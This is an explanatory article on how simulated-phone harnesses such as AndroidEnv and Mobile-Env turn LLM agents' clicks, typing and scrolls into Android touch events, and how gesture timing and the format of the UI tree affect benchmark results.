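# How Simulated Smartphones Test LLM Agents: Turning Clicks into Touch Events, and What the Results Show

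## The parts of a simulated phone, and how Android recognises a gesture

A smartphone agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) operates a phone for a person. The person states a goal in ordinary language, such as "set an alarm for seven", and the model works through the phone's apps one screen at a time until it reaches the goal or gives up. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Many benchmarks run on simulated phones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) gives the general reasons for simulation: interaction with the real world is costly, raises safety and privacy problems, and cannot be reproduced exactly.

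The harness is the software that connects a language model, which produces text, to a phone, which responds to touch. It sets up the phone, shows the agent the screen, carries out the agent's actions and scores the result. A benchmark score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines what the model sees and how much of the work of touching the screen the model must do itself.

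### One cycle of a harness

Suppose the task is to set an alarm, and the clock app is open with an "Add alarm" button near the bottom of the screen. A typical harness then goes through these steps:

1. It captures a screenshot and, in many designs, the UI tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen with their text, type and position.
2. It sends these to the model together with the goal and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with one action, for example CLICK(2), where element 2 is the "Add alarm" button.
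3. It translates the action into touch primitives, the lowest-level events it can send: TOUCH (finger down at a point), then LIFT (finger up).
4. It sends the primitives to the phone. Android treats them as a tap, and the clock app opens its form for a new alarm.
5. It waits for the screen to settle.
6. It captures the screen again and returns to step 2, until the model declares the task finished or uses up its allowance of steps.
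7. It scores the attempt.

Li and colleagues describe environments of this kind as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the environment is in a state s(t), which for a phone is everything stored or running on it, including files, settings and background apps. The agent never sees s(t). It receives an observation o(t), here the screenshot and UI tree, and chooses an action a(t) based on what it has seen and done so far. The environment then moves to a new state with probability P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)), and a reward function assigns a number to the state and action.

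A screenshot can be poor evidence of success because the screen shows only part of the phone's state. A form may show the right time although the agent never saved the alarm. Some harnesses therefore score with a state check, which inspects the phone's files, databases, settings or screen after the agent has acted. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. Each task definition specifies how to prepare the phone, when to end the attempt, and which signals from Android or the app earn a reward. The platform, which DeepMind built to train agents by trial and error on raw touches, could reward an agent for setting an alarm.

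Step 5 includes a wait because Android runs in real time. Toyama and colleagues stress that the operating system does not pause while an agent decides what to do, so animations continue and pages keep loading. If the wait is too short, the model chooses its next action from a screenshot that is already out of date.

### The emulator, ADB and the UI tree

An emulator is a program that runs the full Android operating system on a computer. Toyama and colleagues used the Android Emulator, which comes with Android Studio, Google's toolkit for app programmers. The researcher defines a virtual device with a chosen screen resolution and Android version, and the emulator runs it. Android's own code interprets every touch. A replica, such as a web page built to look and behave like a phone, does not run Android, so its gesture rules come from the browser or the replica's programmers.

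The harness controls the emulator from outside, largely through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a command-line tool that connects a computer to an Android device. AndroidEnv uses ADB to launch apps, check which screen is in front, reset the phone between attempts and collect messages from apps. Other harnesses also use it to send taps and text. ADB works with physical devices too, so the same harness can in principle control a real phone.

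The UI tree comes from Android's own record of what is on the screen. It is a tree because elements nest: a button sits inside a layout, which may sit inside a scrolling list. An entry for the alarm button might look like this (an invented example, simplified):

```
element 2:  ImageButton, "Add alarm"
clickable:  true
bounds:     [468,2040][612,2184]
```

The last line is the bounding box, which gives the button's top-left and bottom-right corners in pixels. The screen here is 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. The box is 144 pixels square, and its centre is at (540, 2112).

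With an element-targeted action such as CLICK(2), the model chooses an entry in this list, and the harness uses that entry's box to work out where to touch. With a coordinate-targeted action such as TAP(540, 2112), the model has to estimate the point from the screenshot. Set-of-Marks is a variant of element targeting in which the harness draws numbered labels on the screenshot, so a model working from the image can still answer with a number.

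The smaller the target, the more accurate the estimate must be. Android measures sizes in density-independent pixels (dp), a unit that keeps an element at roughly the same physical size on different screens. Google's *Touch target size*, a guide to accessible design, recommends targets of at least 48 by 48 dp, about 9 mm across. If the screen in the example has three pixels to the dp, its button is exactly that size. A model that aims for the centre can then be off by up to 72 pixels in any direction and still hit the button. That is about 7% of the screen's width and 3% of its height. Many real targets are smaller.

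Element targeting avoids this problem but has others. Games and maps that draw their own graphics may put nothing useful in the UI tree. The listed box may also differ from the area that responds to touch, because an app can make an element's touchable area larger or smaller than its bounds, as Android Developers' *Manage touch events in a ViewGroup* explains. Either way, the centre of the box is usually safe to tap.

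### From finger events to gestures

An app receives a stream of finger-down, finger-move and finger-up events from the touchscreen, not a ready-made "tap". Android Developers' *Detect common gestures* describes two steps for the app, which gathers these events and then checks whether they meet the criteria for a gesture. Every gesture begins with a finger-down event, and an element that does not handle that event does not receive the moves and the lift that follow. AndroidEnv's touch primitives include no separate "move". A TOUCH followed by a LIFT counts as a press, and a series of TOUCH events along a line counts as scrolling.

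The criteria are limits on time, distance and speed. Android Developers' *ViewConfiguration*, the official reference, defines these limits but doesn't give their default values, which are in Android's source code. The pixel figures below again assume three pixels per dp.

| Threshold | What it settles | Default | In pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap timeout | How long Android waits to see whether a touch will turn into a scroll | 100 ms | |
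| Long-press timeout | How long a still finger must stay down to make a long press | 400 ms | |
| Touch slop | How far a finger may drift before the touch becomes a scroll | 8 dp | 24 |
| Minimum fling velocity | The lowest release speed that starts a fling | 50 dp per second | 150 per second |
| Maximum fling velocity | The highest speed Android allows for a fling | 8,000 dp per second | 24,000 per second |
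| Double-tap interval | The gap between the first lift and the second touch | 40 to 300 ms | |

Most of these numbers appear in the Android Open Source Project's code for Android 7.1. The e Foundation's copy of a more recent version has the same tap and double-tap times. The long-press figure comes from a newer Android Open Source Project change, *Disable deep press when long press is long*, which lowered it from 500 to 400 ms.

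#### Tap or long press

A tap can last longer than the 100 ms tap timeout. A finger that stays still and lifts after 250 ms still produces an ordinary tap, because it has not reached 400 ms. At 400 ms the touch becomes a long press while the finger is still down, so a later LIFT cannot undo it. In Android Developers' reference for gesture listeners, the long-press notice carries only the finger-down event, whereas the fling notice also carries the matching finger-up event.

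Toyama and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly long deliberation can turn an intended tap into a long press. An LLM that takes two seconds to reply would do this every time if it had to issue TOUCH and LIFT as separate actions. The harness can avoid this by sending both events itself, and controlling the time between them, once the model outputs a click.

Users can also change the 400 ms limit. Google's *Touch & hold delay* offers Short, Medium and Long, and recommends a longer delay for people who trigger long presses by accident. Sandler's *Decrease default longpress timeout to 400ms* changes a 500 ms setting to 400 ms during an Android upgrade and leaves any other value alone. A harness that holds the finger down for 450 ms will trigger a long press on an emulator with default settings, but a tap on a phone whose owner has chosen a longer delay.

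#### Tap or scroll

Touch slop exists because human fingers wobble. When a button sits inside a scrolling list, the list receives each touch event first and initially passes it on to the button. Once the finger has drifted further than the slop, the list intercepts the touch and handles the rest as a scroll. The button receives a cancel event and doesn't register a click.

A harness that sends TOUCH and LIFT at the same point produces no drift, so its taps never fail in this way. But a drag of 6 dp, perhaps to nudge a slider, may not register as a drag because it is within the 8 dp slop. A swipe that starts too slowly can also become a long press, because the finger must move 8 dp within 400 ms to cancel the long-press timer.

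Google had the same problem with human users of its Pixel Tablet. According to the configuration file in Evolution X's *Decrease the touch slop to prevent unintentional long presses*, the default slop of 8 dp came to roughly 1.5 mm on that screen, against about 1 mm on a reference device, so the tablet uses 5 dp. The limit can also differ between apps. Apps built with Flutter, a Google toolkit that does its own gesture recognition, use the limit in Flutter's *kTouchSlop top-level constant*. Flutter's developers raised it from 8 to 18 logical pixels, which correspond to dp on Android, after complaints that targets were too hard to hit. A 12 dp drag can therefore scroll one app and count as a tap in another on the same phone.

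#### Drag or fling

Android Developers' *Animate a scroll gesture* distinguishes two kinds of scrolling, dragging and flinging. In a drag, the content follows the finger. In a fling, the finger lifts while moving quickly, and the content keeps scrolling and gradually slows down. The minimum release speed for a fling is 50 dp per second. At that speed, a swipe of 400 dp, about half the height of the example screen, would take eight seconds. Almost any scripted swipe at constant speed is faster, so it ends in a fling unless the harness slows or pauses the finger before lifting it.

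"Scroll down" is therefore an imprecise instruction. The distance the list travels depends on the speed of the swipe as well as its length, and the list keeps moving after the last touch event. If the harness captures the screen too early, the bounding boxes it records will soon be wrong, and the next tap may land on a neighbouring item. The tap may also press nothing. In the same guide's sample code, a new finger-down event only stops the moving content.

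Double taps pose a similar timing problem. The second touch must come within 300 ms of the first lift, and a model that has to look at a new screenshot between two clicks will rarely be that fast, so the harness has to offer the double tap as a single action.

### Choosing, locating and executing

A "click" combines three skills: choosing the step (a new alarm is needed, so press "Add alarm"), locating the target on the screen, and executing a gesture that Android will accept as a tap. Programmers who test apps already separate these skills. They choose the step when they write the test, and Espresso, Android's library for automated app tests, builds the click from separate components. Android Developers' *androidx.test.espresso.action* lists one component that calculates the coordinates, another that describes the size of the area touched, and another that performs the type of click.

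In an agent benchmark, the model takes over that choice, and the designer of the harness decides what else the model must do. With CLICK(2), the model picks the right entry from a list, and the harness finds the point and makes the gesture. With TAP(540, 2112), the model must also find the point. With bare TOUCH and LIFT events, as in AndroidEnv, it must also make the gesture itself, within the limits on time and distance described above. Later harnesses such as Mobile-Env put a wrapper around those events, a layer of code that lets the agent click and scroll and translates these actions into touches.

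This makes success rates from different interfaces hard to compare. A model that understands an app but judges positions badly could do well with CLICK and poorly with TAP. With raw touches, the same model could fail nearly every task only because it replies too slowly to make a tap. Errors in the harness also count against the model. If a scripted long press is 50 ms too short for the phone, the benchmark records a failed task even though the model chose the right action and target.

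## 2021 to 2022: Raw touch and lift events for reinforcement learning

The TOUCH and LIFT primitives come from AndroidEnv, which DeepMind released in 2021 for reinforcement learning research. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn numerical rewards. AndroidEnv's first agents were neural networks, but not language models, that chose their touches based on the screen's pixels.

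Toyama and colleagues wanted one set of actions that would work in every app. Reinforcement-learning programs had beaten people at individual games such as Go, but they tended to over-specialise, and testing broader ability requires many varied tasks that share one interface. Android offered more than two million apps, nearly all operated by touch. The agent used the same screen and touches as a person, so researchers could also compare its scores with human scores. The first release included over 100 tasks in about 30 apps, from pinball and chess to setting a timer.

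### Building gestures from single touches

An action in AndroidEnv consists of a position and a type. The position, (x, y) in [0, 1] × [0, 1], gives the point as a fraction of the screen's width and height. On the 1,080 by 2,400 screen of the alarm example, the centre of the "Add alarm" button at pixel (540, 2112) becomes (0.5, 0.88). The type is TOUCH, LIFT or REPEAT, which repeats the previous action. A LIFT also includes a position, but that position has no effect because the finger is no longer touching the screen.

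A TOUCH that follows a LIFT puts the finger down. A TOUCH that follows another TOUCH moves the finger that is already there. Gestures are therefore sequences, as in these invented examples:

| Gesture | Raw actions |
|---|---|
| Tap | TOUCH (0.5, 0.88), LIFT |
| Long press | TOUCH (0.5, 0.88), REPEAT until the long-press timeout has passed, LIFT |
| Swipe up | TOUCH (0.5, 0.8), TOUCH (0.5, 0.6), TOUCH (0.5, 0.4), LIFT |
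| Drag and drop | TOUCH on the item, several TOUCHes along the path, REPEAT at the destination, LIFT |

Some apps also require a long press before an item can be dragged, so a drag in those apps needs a few REPEATs at the start.

AndroidEnv lets researchers put wrappers around these raw actions. A wrapper can divide the screen into a grid, or combine [LIFT, TOUCH, LIFT] into a single tap. The first LIFT raises the finger if an earlier action left it down, since otherwise the TOUCH would drag it across the screen to the new point. In the project's documentation, Toyama and colleagues also mention hard-coding whole gestures, but add that the real challenge is developing agents that can master the full interface.

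That is hard because an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and it can learn from a reward only after reaching one by chance. A grid of 6 by 9 cells, with a choice of TOUCH or LIFT in each, gives 108 actions. If all are equally likely, the chance that three actions in a row form a tap on one particular cell (LIFT anywhere, TOUCH there, LIFT anywhere) is 1/2 × 1/108 × 1/2, or 1 in 432. The chance is 1 in 46,656 for the shortest swipe between two particular cells, and about 1 in 544 million for a drag through four particular cells in order. Toyama and colleagues give the example of chess, where an agent must find a winning strategy and also discover that pieces move by drag and drop.

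### Timing on a phone that keeps running

Many earlier test beds for reinforcement learning, such as the suite of Atari games, paused after each observation until the agent replied, so the time it took to choose a move didn't affect the result. In AndroidEnv, Android keeps running while the agent decides. Researchers can choose how often to fetch the screen and send actions, but they can't slow Android down or speed it up. Each observation therefore includes the time since the previous one, along with the screen's pixels and orientation.

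The long-press problem described earlier is especially harmful during training. When a delay between TOUCH and LIFT turns a tap into a long press, the agent sees the same two actions lead to different results for no reason visible on the screen.

AndroidEnv's remedy is an optional wait. The researcher sets a value called max_steps_per_second, and the software aims for an interval between steps of

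Δt = 1 / max_steps_per_second.

At ten steps per second, Δt is 100 ms. An agent that needs 30 ms for one decision and 80 ms for the next will still act about every 100 ms. AndroidEnv waits before fetching the new observation, so the wait doesn't make the agent's view of the screen out of date. The rate can also be too low. At two steps per second, a finger that goes down at one step and up at the next stays down for 500 ms, longer than the 400 ms limit, so every intended tap becomes a long press.

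A wait can keep a fast agent's timing steady, but it can't help an agent that takes longer than Δt to decide. This was acceptable for the small networks of 2021, but it rules out most LLM agents. The delay comes from the model rather than the phone. X-LANCE reports that *Mobile-Env*, its later platform built on AndroidEnv, takes about 0.4 ms to send a TOUCH or a LIFT and about 20 ms to capture a screenshot on a desktop computer. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured median reaction times of 567 to 730 ms for current multimodal models that only had to press a key named on the screen. Even the shortest of these medians exceeds the long-press limit.

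Even when the harness sends both events itself, the screen keeps changing while the model works. Dong and colleagues gave an agent 650 ms to press the right key before a prompt vanished. It succeeded in 21 of 42 trials when it generated its answer after the prompt appeared, and in 33 of 42 when the same model had prepared conditional responses beforehand. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested a model that took 5.3 seconds to click a notification. It succeeded every time when the interface waited and never when the notification disappeared after four seconds. Neither test used a phone, but both isolate the condition AndroidEnv imposed on its agents in 2021. AndroidWorld, a widely used phone benchmark for LLM agents, imposes it only in part. In Chen and Wang's comparison of benchmarks, its apps keep running while the agent computes, but a late action doesn't in itself count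 as a failure.

### The 2021 experiments

Toyama and colleagues tested six tasks: catch, rocket sleigh, press button, apple flinger, 2048 and blockinger. They chose these tasks to cover different kinds of touch. Catch needs touches in the right place, 2048 needs swipes, and apple flinger needs drag and drop.

The researchers ran two groups of standard learning algorithms. Three (DQN, IMPALA and R2D2) choose from a fixed list of actions, so they used the 6 by 9 grid with its 108 actions. The other three (DDPG, D4PG and MPO) output continuous numbers. These agents could touch any point on the screen, and they also output a number between 0 and 1, which the wrapper rounded to select TOUCH or LIFT. All six worked from screenshots reduced to 80 by 120 pixels. Because the researchers couldn't speed up Android, they had 128 copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. The results are averages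 over four runs with different random seeds, on a scale where 1.0 is the average human score.

The discrete agents did better overall, and the continuous agents did well only where the app required no complex gestures. Almost every agent solved catch, which has simple controls and frequent rewards. No agent learned anything useful on blockinger, where the agent needs structured controls, has little time and seldom receives a reward.

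Rounding is a plausible reason for the gap between the two groups. To swipe, a continuous agent must keep its action-type number on the same side of 0.5 for several steps while the position changes. If a small error pushes the number across 0.5, the touch becomes a lift and the swipe is interrupted. However, the gap doesn't prove that grids are better than continuous positions, because the algorithms also differed.

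The grid also made pointing much easier than it is in an ordinary app. On the 1,080 by 2,400 screen, each cell would be 180 pixels wide and 267 high. If the harness touched the centre of the chosen cell, it could never hit the 144-pixel "Add alarm" button. The nearest centres, at (450, 2000) and (630, 2000), miss it by 18 pixels horizontally and 40 vertically. A finer grid would fix this but would give the agent many more actions to explore.

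### Gestures as a separate layer

A year later, some of the same DeepMind researchers split the problem into parts. Comanici, Glaese and colleagues (2022), in *Learning how to Interact with a Complex Interface using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with three levels, each trained with its own version of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of every available action and picks the highest:

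1. The top level chooses a class of gesture: tap, swipe or fling.
2. The middle level looks at the screen and chooses the details, such as where to tap or in which direction to fling.
3. The bottom level produces the TOUCH and LIFT actions that carry out the gesture.

Taps and swipes used 54 locations, again in a grid of 6 by 9. This gave 54 taps and 54 × 54 = 2,916 swipes. There were also 8 flings, one for each main compass direction. To keep the swipes manageable, the middle level estimated values for the 54 starting points and 54 end points separately instead of for all 2,916 pairs.

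The bottom level needed a reward of its own, independent of any app. Comanici and colleagues recorded the finger's position at each step, writing **0** when it was off the screen. For a swipe from q₁ to q₂, the reward C is 1 if the most recent positions read

[**0**, q₁, …, q₂, **0**]

with no **0** in between, and C is 0 otherwise. In words, the finger must come down at q₁, stay on the screen, and leave it from q₂. The attempt continues until C equals 1.

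At first the bottom level would almost never produce the requested swipe, so the researchers used hindsight experience replay, which relabels failures. If the agent was meant to swipe from one cell to another but tapped a third, the training data recorded a successful example of that tap. The bottom level's input was only the requested gesture and the last position of the finger, not the screen, so what it learned carried over from app to app. Training it took about ten million steps, which would take more than 11 days on one emulator at ten steps per second. The researchers trained it once and reused it for every task.

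The definition of a swipe doesn't specify timing. A finger could rest on q₁ for ten steps before moving and still earn the reward, although Android might treat the same touches as a long press. The bottom level therefore learned to produce the right sequence of positions, but the timing of the gesture was left to the step rate.

Comanici and colleagues compared the three-level hierarchical agent with an ordinary DQN agent that used raw touches. The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, shows the hierarchical agent's gain over random play as a share of the human gain.

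| Task | Random | Ordinary DQN | Hierarchical agent | Human | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Flinger | 150 | 0 | 1,899 | 3,000 | 61% |
| Blockinger | 0 | 0 | 44,414 | not given | |
| Catch | −0.5 | −0.72 | 0.96 | 1 | 97% |
| Classic 2048 | 1,000 | 1,126 | 1,615 | 6,000 | 12% |
| Dodge | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| Floodit Easy | 2 | 0 | 8.4 | 7 | 128% |
| Nostalgic Racer | 310 | 196 | 372 | 1,000 | 9% |
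| Vector Pinball | 9,000 | 7,478 | 33,240 | 13,000 | 606% |

The hierarchical agent did better than the ordinary agent on all eight tasks and beat the human score on two. The ordinary agent learned almost nothing and did no better than random play on most tasks.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the hierarchy. Comanici and colleagues reported only tasks on which at least one agent improved. Their ordinary DQN agent also failed at the catch task, which nearly all the agents of 2021 had solved with the same number of grid cells, so the baseline may have been unusually weak. The hierarchical agent learned to perform taps, swipes and flings, but people had decided in advance that these gestures were worth learning, so it didn't have to discover them.

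Even so, the comparison shows how much raw-touch scores depended on gestures. On Blockinger, DQN scored zero with raw touches but more than 44,000 with gestures, so the zero didn't show that it couldn't learn the game. On 2048, almost any fling moves the tiles, and the hierarchical agent had flings available from the start, but its score still covered only 12% of the distance from random play to human play. The remaining difficulty there was mostly the game itself. A raw-touch score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to produce the gestures or failed to learn the game.

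### From trained agents to real phones and language models

Toyama and colleagues expected that agents trained in AndroidEnv could run on real devices without changes for a new interface, because the emulator runs the real operating system and a physical phone provides the same pixels and accepts the same touches. They suggested hands-free voice navigation and automated app testing as possible uses.

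This argument is good for the format of the actions but weaker for their timing. An agent that learned its gestures at one step rate on one computer may meet different delays or a different long-press setting on a phone. Both DeepMind studies reported results from simulation only, and it was 2026 before a study of browser-based replicas tested transfer to a real device.

*Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (2024), which introduced the AndroidArena benchmark for LLM agents, gives two reasons for abandoning raw touches and lifts: each one requires another round of inference, and a series of touches can't reproduce a smooth swipe. AndroidArena instead uses UIAutomator, an Android testing framework that clicks and swipes on named elements.

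The objection about overhead doesn't apply to a wrapper that sends the touches itself. Smoothness also depends largely on how many touches the wrapper sends. X-LANCE measured 0.4 ms per touch, so the wrapper could easily send one for every refresh of a 120 Hz screen, which refreshes every 8.3 ms.

Other researchers kept AndroidEnv but hid its raw actions from the model. *AndroidWorld* (2024) uses it with ADB to connect LLM agents to the emulator. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) later replaced AndroidEnv in this setup with uiautomator2, because AndroidEnv needed direct access to the physical machine, which the company's computing cluster didn't allow. The team rewrote the functions that read the emulator's state and the rules that judge success, then tested the new version with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate screens. The model completed 32.8% of the tasks, in line with what other users had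 reported for the original software.

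## 2023 to 2024: Translating click, input and scroll into touch, lift and text

Mobile-Env keeps AndroidEnv's touches and puts a wrapper between them and the language model. X-LANCE, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released it in 2023 and extended it in 2024 to test whether language models could work through an app over several steps. Most of the models tested read only text, so they needed a written description of the screen and a way to act through text. Mobile-Env adds the UI tree to AndroidEnv's observations and a third primitive action, TEXT, which enters characters without the on-screen keyboard.

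The wrapper translates the model's actions and also turns the UI tree into a numbered list that the model can read. Most of the examples below come from WikiHow, an app of how-to articles. The app runs on a stored copy of the site so that every agent sees the same pages. A typical task is to search for an article, open it and go to its author's page.

### From the UI tree to numbered HTML

A raw UI tree consists largely of layout containers that the user never notices. The wrapper drops these and keeps only the visible leaves, which are the elements with nothing nested inside them. It numbers the leaves from 0 and rewrites each one as an element of HTML, the language of web pages. X-LANCE chose HTML because language models see a great deal of it in training. The tag depends on how the name of the element's Android class ends:

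| Android class ends in | HTML tag |
|---|---|
| TextView | p (paragraph) |
| Button or MenuItemView | button |
| ImageView, IconView or Image | img |
| EditText | input |
| anything else | div (a generic block) |

The element's text becomes the content of the tag or, in a text field, its value. Its description, which programmers write mainly for screen readers, becomes the "alt" attribute. The internal name that the programmers gave the element becomes the "class" attribute. WikiHow's search icon, for example, is an ImageView with the internal name search_button and the description "Search". The model sees this line:

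```
<img class="search button" alt="Search" id="2" clickable="true">
```

The line doesn't include the bounding box, so a text model never handles coordinates. WikiHow's opening screen is represented by five such lines: a menu button (0), the logo (1), the search icon (2), the web page below them (3) and the background of the status bar (4).

The conversion also discards each element's position and size, and which elements belong together. If a list has a "Delete" button on every row, the model has to infer from the order of the lines which button goes with which item. The "clickable" attribute can also mislead. A row in a settings menu is often a clickable container around a label that isn't clickable itself. The wrapper drops the container and lists the label as clickable="false", although tapping the label would open the setting, because Android passes a touch up to the row if the label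 doesn't handle it.

Internal names can be worse for agents than no names. In X-LANCE's 2024 tests, agents on the Android home screen mistook the Google icon for the Gmail icon. A person would have recognised the Google logo, but the text version of the icon was an image with the class "g icon".

X-LANCE measured the value of the HTML format in 2023 by running GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 70 WikiHow tasks with four versions of the input:

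| Input to GPT-3.5 | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| HTML and a history of earlier actions | 89% | 5.27 |
| The same fields in the UI tree's own format | 86% | 4.34 |
| HTML without the history | 74% | 5.81 |
| The same words and numbers without HTML markup | 1% | 14.99 |

The three-point gap between HTML and the tree's own format amounts to two tasks out of 70, and X-LANCE ran each test only once, so it is hardly evidence that HTML is better. Without markup, however, the model completed almost no tasks. X-LANCE concludes that the structure helps the model understand the screen. A simpler possible explanation is that the model understood the page but couldn't find the number of the element it had to click. The model must give that number to click anything, and without markup the number sits in a line that may also contain other figures, such as "41,446 views" or "2 years ago".

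### The translation rules

When the model replies, the wrapper applies one of these rules:

| Action | Touch primitives |
|---|---|
| CLICK(id) | 3 TOUCHes at the centre of the element's box, then LIFT |
| Long click | 10 TOUCHes at the centre of the element's box, then LIFT |
| TYPE(text) | one TEXT per token, then Enter |
| INPUT(id, text) | CLICK(id), then TYPE(text) |
| SCROLL(direction) | a run of TOUCHes between 20% and 80% of the screen's height or width, then LIFT |

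For a box with corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) on a screen W pixels wide and H pixels high, the centre in AndroidEnv's coordinates is

c = ((x₁ + x₂) / 2W, (y₁ + y₂) / 2H).

CLICK sends TOUCH(c) three times. The first puts the finger down and the other two hold it in place. Every touch gesture ends with a LIFT, so the wrapper doesn't need the precautionary LIFT that starts AndroidEnv's tap.

Each TEXT action enters one token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. X-LANCE added TEXT because earlier research on web agents had found typing on a screen keyboard, one character at a time, too hard to learn. For example, an agent that hit the right key 95% of the time would type the 11 characters of "Hide gauges", including the space, without a mistake only 57% of the time. Because of TEXT, the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can use a phone's keyboard. The wrapper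 automatically adds Enter, a separate key press outside the three primitives.

SCROLL used ten TOUCHes in the 2023 version, but in later versions the number depends on how far the finger travels. On a screen 2,400 pixels high, the finger travels 1,440 pixels, between y = 480 and y = 1920. It moves up the screen to drag content from further down the page into view.

These rules cover only part of what a person can do with a phone. A model can't pinch to zoom at any level of Mobile-Env, because TOUCH controls a single finger. SCROLL takes a direction but no element, so a model can't use it to move a short list near the top of the screen if the finger's path is outside the list.

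### INPUT(2, hide gauges), step by step

One worked example in X-LANCE's prompt asks the agent to find an article on how to hide gauges, a kind of ear jewellery. The agent is on WikiHow's opening screen, with the five elements listed above, and the right reply is INPUT(2, hide gauges).

Suppose that the search icon's box is [936,84][1080,228] on a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels. The wrapper finds the centre:

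x = (936 + 1080) / 2 = 1008

y = (84 + 228) / 2 = 156

It then divides by the screen's width and height to get (0.933, 0.065). If "hide" and "gauges" are one token each, it sends seven events:

| Order | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TOUCH (0.933, 0.065) | The finger goes down on the search icon |
| 2 | TOUCH (0.933, 0.065) | The finger stays where it is |
| 3 | TOUCH (0.933, 0.065) | The finger stays where it is |
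| 4 | LIFT | Android registers a tap, and WikiHow opens its search field |
| 5 | TEXT "hide" | The first word appears in the field |
| 6 | TEXT "gauges" | The second word appears |
| 7 | Enter | WikiHow runs the search |

Element 2 is a magnifying glass icon, not a text field. The example works because WikiHow responds to the tap by opening a field and placing the cursor in it. TEXT doesn't specify a position, so the characters go wherever the cursor is. If the field opened too slowly, "hide" could be lost and the app would search for "gauges".

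Another example in the prompt shows the result of a similar action, INPUT(2, do ruby rose hair). The search field on the next screen contains "Do ruby rose hair ", with a capital D and a trailing space. A search engine ignores both differences, but either would cause an error in a password field, and a state check that compares a saved file name character by character could reject an otherwise correct result.

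### How long the gestures last

X-LANCE timed each operation on a desktop computer that was emulating a Pixel 2 phone:

| Operation | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TOUCH | 0.41 ms | 0.06 ms |
| LIFT | 0.41 ms | 0.08 ms |
| TEXT | 1.30 s | 0.28 s |
| Capturing a screenshot | 19.94 ms | 21.47 ms |
| Capturing the UI tree | 2.53 s | 1.90 s |

By these figures, the three TOUCHes and the LIFT in the example take less than 2 ms, and the two TEXTs take 2.6 seconds. Capturing the new UI tree takes another 2.5 seconds, so the harness needs over five seconds for one search, not counting the Enter key or the model's inference time. Mobile-Env leaves the UI tree off by default because capturing it is so slow.

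A long click sent as ten TOUCHes with no pause between them lasts about 4 ms, a hundredth of the 400 ms that Android requires for a long press. Android would treat it as an ordinary tap unless something spaced the TOUCHes out.

The spacing has to suit both rules. If the wrapper sends one primitive every Δt, an ordinary click holds the finger down for 3Δt and a long click for 10Δt. For a long-press limit L, the click must end before L and the long click must last at least that long:

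L / 10 ≤ Δt < L / 3.

With the current default of 400 ms, Δt must be at least 40 ms and less than 133 ms. With the older default of 500 ms, it must be at least 50 ms and less than 167 ms. A rate of 8 to 20 primitives per second satisfies both, and AndroidEnv's optional step rate can provide it. At ten steps per second, a click lasts 300 ms and a long click lasts one second, so both work. At five steps per second, a click lasts 600 ms, so every CLICK becomes a long press.

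Anything else the harness does between touches also lengthens the gesture. If it captured a screenshot after every TOUCH, a long click would still last only about 200 ms and would fail. Capturing the UI tree each time instead would hold the finger down for more than seven seconds on an ordinary click.

Network delay has the same effect. In September 2023 X-LANCE added a way to run the emulator on a different machine from the agent, because many computing clusters don't allow the hardware acceleration that the emulator needs. With a delay of 150 ms per message, the three TOUCHes of a click would hold the finger down for 450 ms. A later update let the agent's machine send a group of actions in one message. X-LANCE did this to save time, but it also removes the network delay between touches. A long click needs pauses between touches, however, so the receiving machine has to put them back.

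Specifying a duration avoids this. WebdriverIO, a toolkit for automated app testing, has a *longPress* command that takes the length of the press in milliseconds, with a default of 1,500. On a phone with default settings, that is long enough to register as a long press regardless of how many events the harness sends. *AndroidLens* (2026), a phone benchmark, also specifies the length of a long press, in seconds.

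### When the model is right and the touch is wrong

Even with good timing, each rule can turn a correct decision into the wrong touch. The cases below follow from the rules, and several can occur in an ordinary app such as a clock.

The "Add alarm" button from the earlier example, at [468,2040][612,2184], floats over a list of alarms. If one alarm has the box [0,1980][1080,2172], its centre is (540, 2076), which is inside the button. When the task is to edit this alarm, a model correctly replies with CLICK on its row, but the touch lands on the button and opens the form for a new alarm. Most of the row is uncovered, so a model that names coordinates could tap its left end. A text model can't choose where in the row to tap, but it could scroll the row clear of the button first. The wrapper could also solve the problem by checking which element is on top at the chosen point and moving the touch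 if necessary.

Web pages inside apps cause a different difficulty. On WikiHow's opening screen, the whole page is element 3, a single block with no text, so the model can't read the articles and CLICK(3) would press whatever is in the middle. On the search results page, each title has its own number. The agent can avoid the opening page by using the search icon, but an app without a search function might offer no such alternative. X-LANCE found no usable tree on the page that shows the phone's Android version, and incomplete trees in messaging and banking apps. When a screen has no usable tree, only a model that can see the screenshot has a chance of operating it.

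The automatic Enter suits a search box, where the next step is nearly always to run the search. In a form with fields for a name and a telephone number, pressing Enter after the name may submit the form half-finished. In a messaging app, it may send a draft that the user wanted to check. A text model can't prevent this, because INPUT is its only way of entering text and always ends with Enter.

INPUT doesn't delete anything either. If a model misspells a search and tries again, the wrapper inserts the new words next to the old ones, so the second search is worse than the first. WikiHow has a "Clear query" button, so an agent can empty the field before retyping, with one extra step.

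A UI tree can also be out of date when the wrapper uses it. If a banner loads while the model is working and pushes the page down, the stored boxes no longer match the screen. Fetching a fresh tree before the touch doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the element numbers may have changed. For example, element 2 is the search icon on WikiHow's opening screen but "Clear query" on the results page, so a wrapper that applied an old CLICK(2) to a new list could erase the search. The wrapper would have to confirm that the number still refers to the element the model chose.

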